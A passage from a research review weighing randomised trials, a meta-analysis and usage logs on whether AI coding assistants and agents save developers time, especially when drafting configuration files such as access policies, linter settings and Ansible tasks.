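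Bono and colleagues do not report how often the agent's suggestions were correct. Without that figure, readers cannot tell whether participants caught the agent's mistakes or copied its answers, so the trial provides little evidence about correction effort. If the suggestions were nearly always right, the result mainly shows how much time people save by copying a good answer.

Three smaller points affect how far the scores can be trusted. The agent group was somewhat more experienced, with 84% having more than three years in the field, compared with 76% of the control group. Bono and colleagues found that experience significantly affected only the accuracy of merging policies, so they adjusted that figure. A language model graded the rollout plans, and the grading weights in the paper's main text differ from those in the grading instructions in its appendix. Finally, all three authors work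 for Microsoft, which sells the agent, and they tested it on the jobs it was built for, which are only part of an administrator's work.

The authors acknowledge several limits. The environment was simulated, and real organisations add compliance rules, established habits and integration costs. Freelancers may differ from in-house administrators, though this worries them less because experience made no difference to most results. Experience is only part of the possible difference, however. In-house administrators know which groups exist and why each policy was written, so they may need less of the searching that the agent replaces. The authors also did not measure what people learn over time or whether they come to rely on the agent too much.

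### The 2024 Security Copilot trial

An earlier Microsoft trial used the same recruitment, pay formula and accuracy adjustment as the 2025 trial, so the agreement between their results is not independent confirmation. Bono and Xu (2024, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*) tested an AI assistant that searches and summarises records in Entra and in Intune, Microsoft's service for managing computers and phones. They analysed data from 181 freelancers who diagnosed failed sign-ins, explained device policies and looked for the causes of device faults. As in the later trial, participants had read-only access.

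With the assistant, the average score rose from 5.18 to 6.97 out of 11, or 34.53%. Time fell by 29.79% with accuracy held constant. The results varied widely by type of question:

- On questions that people answered in their own words, the adjusted time fell by 61% and answers contained about two and a half times as many relevant facts.
- On questions where people ticked all the correct options, it fell by 24%.
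- On multiple-choice questions with one correct answer, people with the assistant took 25% longer.

The task closest to reading a configuration file was to summarise how a device policy would affect users. Control participants took an adjusted 19.27 minutes and found 18% of the key facts, while people with the assistant took 5.43 minutes and found 69%. Part of that gain probably arose because the assistant can write such a summary by itself. A developer who has to decide whether a policy is safe to apply gets less help from a summary and still has to check its accuracy.

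Bono and Xu give two explanations for the slower multiple-choice answers. The assistant took longer to respond than a web page takes to load, and participants spent much of the extra time on the first of the four questions, apparently learning how to use the assistant. Without that question, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Waiting may also slow down short configuration edits. If a developer already knows which value to type, a few seconds of waiting can take more time than the assistant saves.

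These questions also exposed a weakness in the accuracy adjustment. Control participants who knew the answer responded quickly, while those who didn't know spent longer searching and gained little. The fitted line therefore predicted shorter times for higher scores, as if control participants could have improved their answers by spending less time on them.

A quarter of the trial's control group said they had used another AI tool, mostly ChatGPT, so the trial did not compare the assistant with work done entirely without AI. People with the assistant also overestimated the time they saved. The average saving was about 18 minutes, but 64.5% of them thought they had saved more than 20 minutes and 41.9% thought more than 30. Their mental load seemed to fall, as they rated the work 32 out of 100 for effort, against 45 in the control group. Bono and Xu caution that a laboratory cannot fully reproduce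 live operations, and they call for field experiments.

### Reading a policy with and without a summary

Neither Microsoft trial timed reading separately. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026) came closer in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* by measuring how quickly and accurately people could work out what an access policy allows. They used Amazon Web Services (AWS) policies, which administrators write in JSON, a text format of nested names and values.

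Even a short policy can be hard to read. In one of the researchers' examples, a musician wants to make some songs and lyrics public. One rule allows everyone to read everything, and a second denies access to everything except two folders, so the reader has to combine both rules and a double negative to see the result. The researchers' tool, PolicySummarizer, calculates exactly which files the policy makes public and has a language model shorten the result to a pattern covering the two folders. It then measures how closely the pattern matches the exact result and discards the pattern if the match falls below a limit set by the user.

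In the study, 41 graduate students and current or former software engineers reviewed policies in the role of security auditors. In one task, they listed everything made accessible by a policy with several narrow rules and one broad rule that opened every storage folder. In the other, they compared two versions of a policy that looked different but allowed exactly the same requests.

| Question | Correct with JSON only | Correct with summary |
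|---|---|---|
| List everything the policy opens | 61.0% | 100.0% |
| Give an example outside the intended folder | 70.7% | 85.4% |
| Which paths did the change open? (none) | 43.9% | 95.1% |
| Which paths did the change close? (none) | 39.0% | 92.7% |

The average time to list what the policy allowed fell 26%, from 146.8 to 108.2 seconds, and the average time to compare the versions fell 43%, from 185.8 to 105.7 seconds. Self-rated mental demand fell from 5.17 to 3.27 on a seven-point scale.

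These times are less trustworthy than the accuracy scores. Every participant did each task with the JSON first and then repeated it with the summary, because seeing the summary first would have given away the answer. Participants were therefore quicker the second time partly because they had already read the policies, so Vatsa and colleagues treat the timing as secondary evidence. To check the accuracy scores, the researchers assumed that the whole gain on the second question came from seeing the policy twice. On that question, half of the people who had been wrong corrected themselves. At the same rate, about 33, 30 and 29 of the 41 participants would have been right on the other three questions, compared with the 41, 39 and 38 who actually were.

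More than half of the study's participants saw a change in access where none existed. This matters for AI drafts because an agent may rearrange much of a policy without changing what it allows. A reviewer then has to read every changed line, and may waste time on a difference that has no effect or approve one that changes access. A reliable summary could shorten the review, but the study did not test whether people corrected policies any faster.

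### Files that people write themselves

The closest match to writing a configuration file from an AI draft is a small experiment with linters, programs that check code against style rules. A linter's settings file specifies which rules to enforce and how strictly. In *Still Manual?*, Zhang, Gan and colleagues (2026) built a system that drafts settings for Checkstyle, a Java linter, from a written style guide. They gave 14 people six style rules each and up to ten minutes per rule to write the matching settings. Seven of them received the system's drafts, and all 14 could use the internet and AI chatbots.

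People with drafts took an average of 226.5 seconds per rule, compared with 337.7 without. The reported figure of "49.1% faster" divides the saving by the shorter time, but the time per rule fell by 33%. The difference in quality was much bigger, as 95.2% of answers were entirely correct with a draft and 23.8% without. Participants without drafts said they sometimes gave up or submitted an answer to avoid running out of time, so their average probably understates how long they would have needed to get the rules right.

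Still, the experiment hardly tested the effort of correcting drafts. Only two of the 42 answers from people with drafts were wrong, each time because a novice assumed that Checkstyle supported a rule that it doesn't. The drafts seem to have been right. Across the full style guide, however, the system's settings were completely correct for only about 72% of rules. At that rate, one or two of the six drafts would normally contain a mistake, and a participant who had to find it might have saved much less time. Zhang and colleagues paired people with similar backgrounds and put one of each pair in each group, but they do not say that they did so at random.

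The available figures for Terraform, Kubernetes, Ansible and build workflows are even less well controlled. IBM's *Transforming the way developers learn and work* (2023) reports gains of 20% to 45% in "initial build productivity" for Ansible files during an early test of its assistant. It describes no comparison group or method of measurement, and its wording refers to the first build, not later corrections. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) notes that published accuracy and helpfulness figures for tools that use AI to run Kubernetes systems typically come from live use, with no comparison against the same work without the model, so they cannot show whether the tool helped or the problem was easy.

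*How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* reports on 105 engineers who used a chatbot while building a network of about 700 devices. They rated 68.1% of the answers they assessed as helpful, but they assessed fewer than one answer in ten. The study had no control group and did not time the work. To protect the network, the organisers had disabled the chatbot's ability to change device settings. In the longest conversation, a junior engineer set up a switch command by command over 42 exchanges. Timing that session and a similar one without the chatbot would have directly measured authoring time.

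In a small comparison at Janea Systems, a software consultancy, four engineers packaged an application, built an automated pipeline to test and deploy it, and set up a web application with a database in Microsoft's cloud. *Up to 24% Faster* (Brychczynski, 2025) reports that they were 5% slower with AI. About half of the AI's solutions worked at the first attempt, and the engineers often spent more time fixing them than they would have needed to write the files themselves.

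The result is weak evidence in either direction. According to Brychczynski's *Speedup in Software Engineering* (2025), each engineer solved two problems alone and two different ones with AI, then reported the time in a survey. With so few people, one unusually hard problem could produce a 5% difference, and neither article mentions random assignment. Coding agents have also improved greatly since the company published the results in mid-2025. However, the engineers described a case that the Microsoft trials and the linter experiment barely tested, in which a draft looks usable but contains errors that take time to find.

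At least one large randomised trial of programmers included work on configuration files. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), 96 Google engineers did a task that involved writing code, testing it and updating build files. The trial measured AI's effect on the total time for the task, so it cannot show whether AI saved time on the build files.

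## Randomised trials of coding assistants

Randomised trials of ordinary programming give better evidence about time savings than anything published about configuration files, but their results range from 56% less time with AI to 19% more. Much of that spread comes from differences in participants, tasks and measures. Researchers in the most recent trial also had trouble finding developers still willing to work without AI.

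### The early trials

For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues recruited 95 freelance programmers through Upwork in May and June 2022. They gave GitHub Copilot to 45 of them, chosen at random. The other 50 had no Copilot but could search the web. Everyone had to write a toy web server in JavaScript, a short program that reads a web request as text and returns the right page or error message. Each participant was timed from receiving a copy of the project until their code passed 12 tests, which they could see.

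People with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and people without it took 161, a reduction of 56% (95% interval 21% to 89%). Only 35 people in each group finished, so the comparison leaves out a quarter of the participants. If Copilot helped some weaker programmers to finish, their slow times would count only in the Copilot group, and the estimated time saving would be too small. The recorded times included breaks, but participants had good reason not to take any, because they earned $160 for finishing within half an hour and $20 if they needed more than two and a half hours.

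Google's trial in the summer of 2024 used a task closer to everyday work. According to *How much does AI impact development speed?*, each of the 96 engineers received an unfinished change of ten files and 474 lines and had to turn it into a service that logs messages from a fictional product. The researchers randomly chose which engineers could use three AI features of Google's code editor. These features completed code as engineers typed, adjusted pasted code and wrote code from a description. The researchers measured how long the task took using logs from the editor and related tools.

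Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, 16% less than the 114 minutes taken by those without it. After adjusting for seniority, daily hours of coding and earlier use of AI tools, the researchers' best estimate was a 21% reduction. The interval runs from a 40% reduction to a 3% increase, so the trial does not quite rule out that AI made no difference. The engineers knew Google's systems but had never seen the code they were changing, which probably left more for the AI to help with. Google had trained the feature that writes code from a description on six programming languages, none of them a configuration format, so it may have helped less with the build files than with the C++ code.

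Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied developers' everyday work at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer in 2022 and 2023. Each company randomly chose which developers or teams got Copilot first. The analysis covers 4,867 developers and counts the pull requests each completed per week, but does not measure how long their work took.

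Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week (standard error 10.3 points, 95% interval about 6% to 46%). If they worked the same hours on changes of the same size, each change took 21% less time (1 ÷ 1.26 = 0.79). Pull request counts can't confirm either condition. For example, a developer who splits one change into two doubles her count without doing more work.

The 26% combines three very different estimates: 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, the last with a standard error of 43 points. More precise estimates get more weight in the average, so Microsoft's accounts for nearly two thirds of it. Accenture had also abandoned another trial after laying off 42% of the participants. That trial's estimate was −39%, also very imprecise, and including it lowers the average to 21%. The pull request counts were noisy partly because developers at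 Microsoft completed none in almost two thirds of the weeks.

The companies could randomise access to Copilot but not its use. Only 8.5% of the invited developers at Microsoft signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminders months later raised the share to 42.5%. By then the control group was asking for Copilot too, and Microsoft ended the trial early. Cui and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on users from the difference between the groups. Suppose the invited group completes 10% more pull requests than the control group, and its share of Copilot users is 40 percentage points higher. The gain per user is then 10% ÷ 0.4 = 25%. This assumes that an invitation has no effect on people who ignore it. Because the 26% estimate is per user, a company that only offers the tool should expect a smaller gain, at least until most of its developers use it.

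### METR's early-2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a non-profit research institute that evaluates AI systems, wanted to avoid both set exercises and counts of output. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, they point out that the models had probably seen many programs like Peng's web server in training. They timed developers on real tasks, which the developers had described before random assignment determined whether they could use AI.

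Sixteen developers took part. Each had worked on their project for five years on average and had contributed about 1,500 commits. The projects were about ten years old, averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for contributions. For each task the trial went as follows:

1. The developer described a task that needed doing anyway, such as a bug to fix, and kept it to about two hours or less.
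2. The developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without.
3. A simulated coin toss decided whether AI was allowed. If it was, the developer could use any AI tool or none. If it wasn't, even AI autocomplete was off limits.
4. The developer did the work while recording the screen, sent it for review and made the changes the reviewer asked for.
5. The developer reported the hours spent before and after the review.

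METR paid the developers $150 an hour. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

The tasks with AI took 34% longer on average, but that figure is misleading. By chance, the coin had assigned slightly harder tasks to AI, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

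**log(actual time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI)**

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not. The δ term accounts for the expected length of the task, and β measures the effect of AI. The change in time is e^β − 1, so the estimated β of 0.174 means that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

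### Why the developers were slower

Becker and colleagues checked 21 possible explanations against recordings, surveys and subsets of the tasks. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer for the other ten. They warn that the trial was too small to test each explanation properly, so the five are best read as likely candidates.

Three of the five factors concern the projects and how well the developers knew them. The slowdown was larger on tasks where developers called themselves experts or needed little documentation. One developer said that agent mode could not do better than the dedicated maintainer of a specialised part of the code. AI also performed badly on large projects, where it sometimes changed unrelated parts of a file. It also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as why one odd line had to stay to support older data.

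A fourth possible cause of the slowdown is unreliable output. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and one lost at least an hour on a task before discarding all the AI's changes and starting again by hand. Every developer reported having to modify AI-written code, and 56% often had to make major changes. In the recordings, they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it. Those shares are too small to explain the slowdown alone, because the extra time makes up 16% of a task that takes 19% longer, and AI also reduced the time spent writing code and searching for information. Increases in prompting and idle time probably account for the rest.

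The last possible explanation for the slowdown is over-optimism. Developers did not have to use AI, but they kept using it because they thought it helped. Some may also have kept using it because it made the work easier, even though it took longer, and 69% went on using Cursor after the trial.

Becker and colleagues consider cheating an unlikely explanation for the slowdown, because they saw AI used in only three of 54 recordings where it was not allowed. They also doubt that an unfamiliar editor was the cause, because developers who used similar editors with and without AI allowed were still 24% slower with it. Unfinished tasks don't explain the result either, as developers who completed everything they had committed to were 21% slower.

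### Objections to the early-2025 trial

The most common objection is that the participants were new to Cursor. More than half had never used it, and Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, suggested that the trial mainly measured people at the bottom of a steep learning curve. The one developer recorded as having more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was faster with AI.

Nate Rush, one of the trial's two lead researchers, replied that earlier trials had found gains among people with no more experience, so inexperience alone cannot explain why this one differed. More than 90% of the participants had prompted language models before. Leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made no clear difference. According to *On METR's AI Coding RCT*, an online discussion, 14 of the 16 rated themselves average or better Cursor users by the end.

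The evidence from the fast, experienced developer has also become weaker. After publication, another participant, who had been slower with AI, told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. Counting him among the experienced users reduces their apparent speed-up from about 25% to about zero. Rush accepts that some skills may take hundreds of hours to learn, and data from two people cannot settle that question. He also notes that heavy users of AI may get worse at working without it, which would make AI look more helpful than it is.

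Other critics questioned the hourly pay because it gave developers no reason to hurry. METR had considered a bonus for each finished task, but expected developers to split tasks up or lower their standards in response. Hourly pay applied to tasks with and without AI, so it would distort the comparison only if it slowed people more when they used AI.

The reported hours may also be inaccurate, because developers could work on several tasks at once. One of them said in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he had often gone on social media while a prompt was running and stayed there long after it finished, though less so during the trial. Becker and colleagues repeated the calculation using the length of the screen recordings and found a slowdown of 25%, against 24% for reported hours on the same tasks, so misreporting probably had little effect on the result.

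Developers with AI may also have done more than the task required, such as adding tidier tooling. They wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast, though this difference could be due to chance. However, developers who said AI had widened their tasks were slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

Two objections have held up better. First, the participant quoted above kept tasks out of the trial if they seemed too important or too daunting to do without AI, and also kept out large open-ended ones where he thought AI would have helped most. Second, the trial was small. Treating both developers and tasks as random samples gave a somewhat wider interval, and the original interval already began at +2%. For that participant alone, the estimate ranged from a large slowdown to a 40% speed-up.

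Most of the tasks date from February and March 2025. Becker and colleagues said that better models could speed up the same developers on the same projects, and METR soon began another trial to test this.

### METR's late-2025 trial

The new trial started in August 2025, as many open-source developers were moving to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reports on 57 developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers came from the earlier trial, and the other 47 worked on a wider mix of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The trial assigned tasks by coin toss, as before.

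The returning developers' time changed by −18% (interval −38% to +9%), and the new developers' by −4% (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero. The −18% is hard to compare with the earlier +19% because six of the original 16 developers did not return and the intervals for these two estimates overlap between +2% and +9%. Still, the review *Vibe Coding* (2026) is wrong to call the original group's estimate essentially unchanged.

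METR considers its own figures unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. An increasing share of developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them by hand. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

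In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and 50% on the other four, a total of 138 of 600 minutes, or 23%. If she withholds those four from the trial, the measured saving can only be 5%. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair, so 5% is correct for the six tasks she submitted, but it is far too low for her work as a whole.

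Skipping tasks after random assignment biases the comparison itself. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. If developers skip mainly the hard tasks, the ones they complete by hand are easier than the ones they complete with AI, which makes AI look slower than it is. Including developers' forecasts in the regression corrects for this only as far as they foresaw which tasks would be hard.

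METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It believes this contributed to the refusals, but that developers' higher expectations of AI mattered more.

Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, also found it hard to say how long a task had taken. In the invented Terraform example above, the same work came out as 40% slower or 50% faster, depending on how time was measured. Some developers said that AI changed which tasks they attempted or the quality of the result, so the work done on equal tasks was not always equal.

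METR concludes that AI probably did speed up these developers by early 2026 and that the true saving is probably larger than its estimates, but it calls the data very weak evidence for how much larger. TFD, a pseudonymous blogger, used the published data to make a rough guess in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026). TFD found a saving of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The saving rose to about 20% when TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the ones with the largest gains. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favour a high figure and does not offer 20% as a best guess.

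METR is considering several new designs, each with a weakness of its own:

- Shorter and more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, might persuade more people to follow the coin toss, but would cover less of their normal work.
- If chance assigned whole people to work with or without AI, nobody could withhold single tasks, but even more developers might refuse to take part.
- Set tasks would remove the choice of task altogether, at the cost of the realism that METR had aimed for.

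*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) studied developers at a company that programs industrial robots. They had between 30 and 60 minutes for each of six set tasks, and a researcher noted when they said they were finished. A team lead graded the results knowing which came from the agent, so the grades may partly reflect the lead's opinion of AI.

### Pooling the results

The trials so far compare as follows. The intervals for Google and for Cui and colleagues are converted from the published estimates.

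| Trial | What chance decided | What the researchers counted | Result with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Who got Copilot | Minutes on one task | −56% time | −89% to −21% |
| *How much does AI impact development speed?* | Who got three AI features | Minutes on one task | −21% time | −40% to +3% |
| Cui and colleagues | Who got access first | Pull requests per week | +26% output | +6% to +46% |
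| Becker and colleagues | Which tasks allowed AI | Reported hours | +19% time | +2% to +39% |
| METR, returning developers | Which tasks allowed AI | Reported hours | −18% time | −38% to +9% |
| METR, new developers | Which tasks allowed AI | Reported hours | −4% time | −15% to +9% |

A meta-analysis combines such results statistically. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, pooled 16 estimates from 14 studies of productivity, ten of them randomised trials. Nine of the studies measured completion time, four counted commits and one counted lines of code. To put minutes and commits on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between the groups by how much individuals vary:

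**g ≈ (average with AI − average without AI) ÷ standard deviation**

For completion times, the sign is reversed so that a positive g always favours AI. The full formula also includes a small correction for small samples. In Google's trial, the groups differed by 18 minutes and the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual times vary, was about 60 minutes, so g was about 0.3.

The pooled estimate was g = 0.33, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.58. If results follow a bell curve, the average developer with AI does better than about 63% of developers without it. The time saved depends on how much individual times vary, so g cannot be read as a percentage of time saved. An estimate of 0.33 means 20 minutes on a task where times have a standard deviation of an hour, but about three minutes on a short configuration file where the standard deviation is ten minutes.

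The average also hides large differences between studies. I², the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain, was 99%. From the published variance between studies, the effect in a new setting could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to +1.3, which includes a substantial loss. The setting explained about a third of the variation:

| Studies | Pooled g |
|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.73 |
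| Companies | 0.19 |
| Open-source projects | 0.01 |
| Lower risk of bias | 0.08 |
| Higher risk of bias | 0.50 |

Among the three settings, only the laboratory estimate differs clearly from zero. Laboratory tasks are short and well defined, and require little knowledge of existing code. The studies with a lower risk of bias found hardly any effect (0.08, interval −0.29 to 0.45), but the difference between them and the other studies could be due to chance.

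Maier and colleagues also added the studies one by one in order of publication. The estimate settled at about 0.33 and did not rise as models improved. They suggest that model capability may not be the main source of the gains, but their data give this little support, because a running average changes slowly and could hide the benefit of better models if later studies took place in more demanding settings. Their search also covers only publications up to 2025, so it does not include METR's late-2025 results.

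*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (November 2026) found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in this research, with a typical study using five. It also concludes that AI assistants can help, but that nobody can yet say by how much without knowing the context.

### Trials of current agents

No randomised trial published since February 2026 appears to compare a current coding agent with work done entirely without AI. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), an economics paper from May, claims that all the productivity studies it reviews tested only tools that complete code or answer questions. This slightly overstates the case, because developers in METR's early-2025 trial used Cursor's agent on 55% of the tasks where AI was allowed. But the agents of early 2025 needed much more guidance than today's.

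Newer studies tend to compare one AI tool with another, or to give AI to everyone. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues as the first controlled comparison of agents with assistants like Copilot. According to RDEL's *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?*, 20 experienced Copilot users who were new to agents solved tasks with both Copilot and OpenHands, an agent, in random order. The agent reduced their effort and completed some tasks they might not have managed alone, but they struggled to understand what it had done. Nobody worked without AI, so the experiment cannot show whether either tool saves time over writing the code by hand.

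In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), ten experienced developers built parts of a web application with Copilot and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers timed each task until the code passed hidden tests, then interviewed the developers. This design suits the study's question of how well people understand code that an agent wrote for them, but again there is no unaided group. A fair unaided group will become harder to find as more developers rely on agents.

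### What carries over to short configuration files

The percentages from these trials do not transfer directly, because the tasks were much longer than most configuration edits. Without AI, the web server took 161 minutes and Google's task 114, and METR's tasks averaged two hours. Writing a prompt and waiting for an answer take a few minutes however short the file is. If a draft saves a share *s* of the manual time *T*, and prompting and waiting cost a fixed *c* minutes, then:

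**net saving = s × T − c**

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a draft saves 40% of the manual time after reading and correcting, but adds a fixed overhead of four minutes. The developer saves 44 minutes, or 37%, on a two-hour task, saves nothing on a ten-minute edit, and loses time on anything shorter. With any fixed overhead, there is a task length below which a draft loses time. A developer who has an agent draft ten similar files from one prompt spreads the overhead over all ten.

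METR's finding about familiarity probably applies to configuration files too. An engineer who maintains the same cluster every day resembles METR's experts, who gained least. But many developers write a Terraform file or a build workflow only a few times a year and have to look up the syntax each time, so they may gain more. One of METR's developers had never used Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at points such as a commit, and estimated that the job would have taken three hours longer without AI. Developers in the trial overestimated their savings, but they reported the most help on this kind of task.

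Unwritten knowledge probably matters at least as much for configuration files, which contain many site-specific values, as it did in METR's projects. An agent that can query the live system could find some of those values, but few tools in these trials could have done so.

The trials also differ in when they stopped timing. Peng and colleagues and Google both stopped when the code passed its tests, but few infrastructure programs have tests that could mark that point. METR's method is a better model because it includes the time developers spent on changes after review. That time averaged 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, a difference that could be due to chance. METR's method still misses errors that appear weeks later. In a trial with 151 participants, Borg (2025) found no significant difference in how easily other developers later changed Java code written with and without AI, but Java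 code is easier to test than an access policy.

None of these trials timed anyone writing an agent instruction file. One participant lost time repeatedly correcting the same small breaches of his project's coding conventions, and thought he could have avoided many of them with stored instructions, which he had not got round to writing. METR timed each task separately, so it would have counted the time saved by such a file but not necessarily the time spent writing it.

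## What usage logs show about how people edit AI drafts

Usage logs record the ordinary work of thousands of people, including people who edit AI-drafted configuration files, whom the randomised trials barely studied. In what appears to be the largest published record of this kind, Ansible users accepted 66% of the drafts they were offered and kept 49% without major changes. Neither figure shows whether the drafts saved time, because the logs contain no comparable work done without AI drafts.

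### Ansible Lightspeed

*Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues, 2024) analysed logs from April 2023 to May 2024, when Lightspeed was a free preview. Lightspeed's drafts averaged about six lines and appeared in grey until the user accepted or rejected them. The preview used a small model with 350 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), while paying customers had a larger one. The preview model received only the part of the file above the cursor, so it could not look up a value in another file.

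The logs cover 10,696 people who agreed to share their data. The analysis of edits includes only the 3,910 who used the tool on more than one day, because one-time visitors may only have tried toy examples. A program compared each accepted draft with the task as it later stood in the file and calculated how much had changed.

| What the user did with the draft | Drafts | Share of accepted | Share of all |
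|---|---|---|---|
| Did not accept it | 21,161 | | 34.1% |
| Accepted it and left it unedited | 24,811 | 60.6% | 40.0% |
| Accepted it and edited less than half | 5,672 | 13.9% | 9.1% |
| Accepted it, edited less than half, but changed the module | 306 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Accepted it and edited half or more | 2,713 | 6.6% | 4.4% |
| Accepted it and then deleted it | 7,436 | 18.2% | 12.0% |
| Total | 62,099 | 40,938 drafts | |

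The usual acceptance rate is the share of drafts that users accept, here 40,938 ÷ 62,099, or 65.9%. It includes the 7,436 drafts that users went on to delete. Sahoo and colleagues therefore propose a strong acceptance rate, which counts a draft only if the user accepted it, did not delete it, edited less than half of it and left its critical parts alone. For Ansible, the critical part is the module name, because the settings below it depend on which module the task uses. Only the unedited and lightly edited drafts qualify:

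**strong acceptance rate = (24,811 + 5,672) ÷ 62,099 = 49.1%**

About a quarter of the accepted drafts fail this test. The rate is a better guide to how much of the model's work survived, but it can still misjudge a draft. Suppose Lightspeed had drafted the Apache task shown at the start of this report for a Debian server, where the right destination is `/etc/apache2/apache2.conf`:

- A user who corrects the destination has changed one line of four, so the draft counts as strongly accepted.
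- A user who corrects both the source and the destination has changed two lines of four. If the program counts whole lines, the draft now fails, although the second correction may have taken only seconds.
- A user who shortens the module name from `ansible.builtin.template` to `template` has also made the draft fail, although both names run the same module.
- A user who notices nothing leaves the wrong destination in place, and the draft counts as a complete success.

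### What users changed

In most of the lightly edited drafts, users changed only values, such as variable names, numbers and text. They less often changed a setting's name along with its value, or added or removed a setting, and they almost never changed a name alone. A short task label rarely contains these values, but a current agent that can read the rest of the project might fill in more of them correctly.

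Users changed the module in 1,710 accepted drafts. Sahoo and colleagues sorted these by likely reason, and one draft could have several:

- **Shorter name (346 drafts).** Lightspeed automatically wrote module names in full, as Ansible's style guidance recommends, and some users preferred the short form.
- **General-purpose commands (352).** These edits involved `command` or `shell`, two modules that run whatever command the user writes. They can often replace a specialised module, and a user may not know that the specialised one exists.
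- **Another module with a similar function (336).** Ansible often has several modules that can do the same job.
- **Reorganisation (211).** Users grouped tasks into a block or added features such as a loop, so the draft was incomplete but not necessarily wrong.
- **Unexplained (586).** The researchers could not account for about a third of the edits.

Many of these edits reflect taste more than error, but the strong acceptance rate counts them all as rejections. This has little effect on the rate. Even if all 346 drafts with shortened names were otherwise fine, counting them as accepted would raise it by only about half a percentage point.

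### Why acceptance rates are hard to compare

Sahoo and colleagues, who work for Red Hat and IBM, the companies behind Lightspeed, compare its 65.9% with rates of about 21% to 34% for general coding assistants. The gap is probably due partly to when the tools offer drafts. Lightspeed offers one only after someone has written a label and pressed Enter, while GitHub Copilot, at the time, offered one whenever the programmer paused, so many of its suggestions reached people who had not asked for help.

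Copilot's acceptance rates for configuration files were much lower. In *Harnessing the Potential of Gen-AI Coding Assistants in Public Sector Software Development*, Ng, Fauzi and colleagues (2024) report on 70 developers in Singapore who used Copilot from October 2023 to January 2024. The developers accepted 30.4% of its suggestions for Terraform files, but 16.6% for JSON and 13.9% for YAML, the format that Ansible uses. Each figure is based on a few hundred accepted suggestions or fewer, and different people worked on different file types, so the differences are weak evidence of which format suits AI best.

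The acceptance figures leave out drafts from the nearly two thirds of Lightspeed's users who never came back. If some of them left because the drafts were poor, the acceptance rate for all users would be lower. Others left for different reasons, since about two thirds of the negative comments came from people who could not get the tool to work.

Even a rate that researchers measure consistently may not track productivity. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, matched 2,047 survey responses from Copilot users with those users' logs. Besides acceptance, they measured persistence, the share of accepted suggestions that were still in the file, unchanged or with less than a third of their characters edited, after 30 seconds to ten minutes. They expected persistence to be informative because a suggestion that a developer accepts and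 later removes wastes time twice.

Acceptance was the better predictor of how productive people felt, but its correlation with their average rating was only 0.24, so it accounts for about 6% of the differences in ratings between users. The survey did not measure how fast they worked. Sahoo and colleagues believe their stricter rate is closer to what users mean by acceptance, but they did not test it against time or quality.

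### Edits to ordinary code

Lightspeed's logs are more than two years old, and they record what became of each draft but not the steps in between. A newer dataset, DECODE, records those steps for ordinary code. In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) collected the accepted suggestions of 1,141 developers who used an extension for the code editor VS Code. The extension saved the file whenever the developer paused for a second. The researchers used these saved versions to trace 5,831 suggestions over time and extract 53,614 before-and-after pairs. All are in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, so DECODE contains no configuration files. The suggestions came from models dating from 2024 and early 2025.

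Developers abandoned 31% of the suggestions within 15 minutes. They mostly kept a suggestion nearly whole or removed it, and in 36% of cases the developer had added less than 5% of the final code. By the end of the record, nothing was left of 1,121 suggestions (19%). Lightspeed users deleted a similar share, 18%, but the two studies selected their drafts so differently that the match may be a coincidence.

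The edits themselves look different from those to Ansible tasks. A language model sorted them by type and agreed with human raters on 94% of a sample:

| Type of edit | Share of edited versions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changing what the code does | 56% | Adding a method or new logic |
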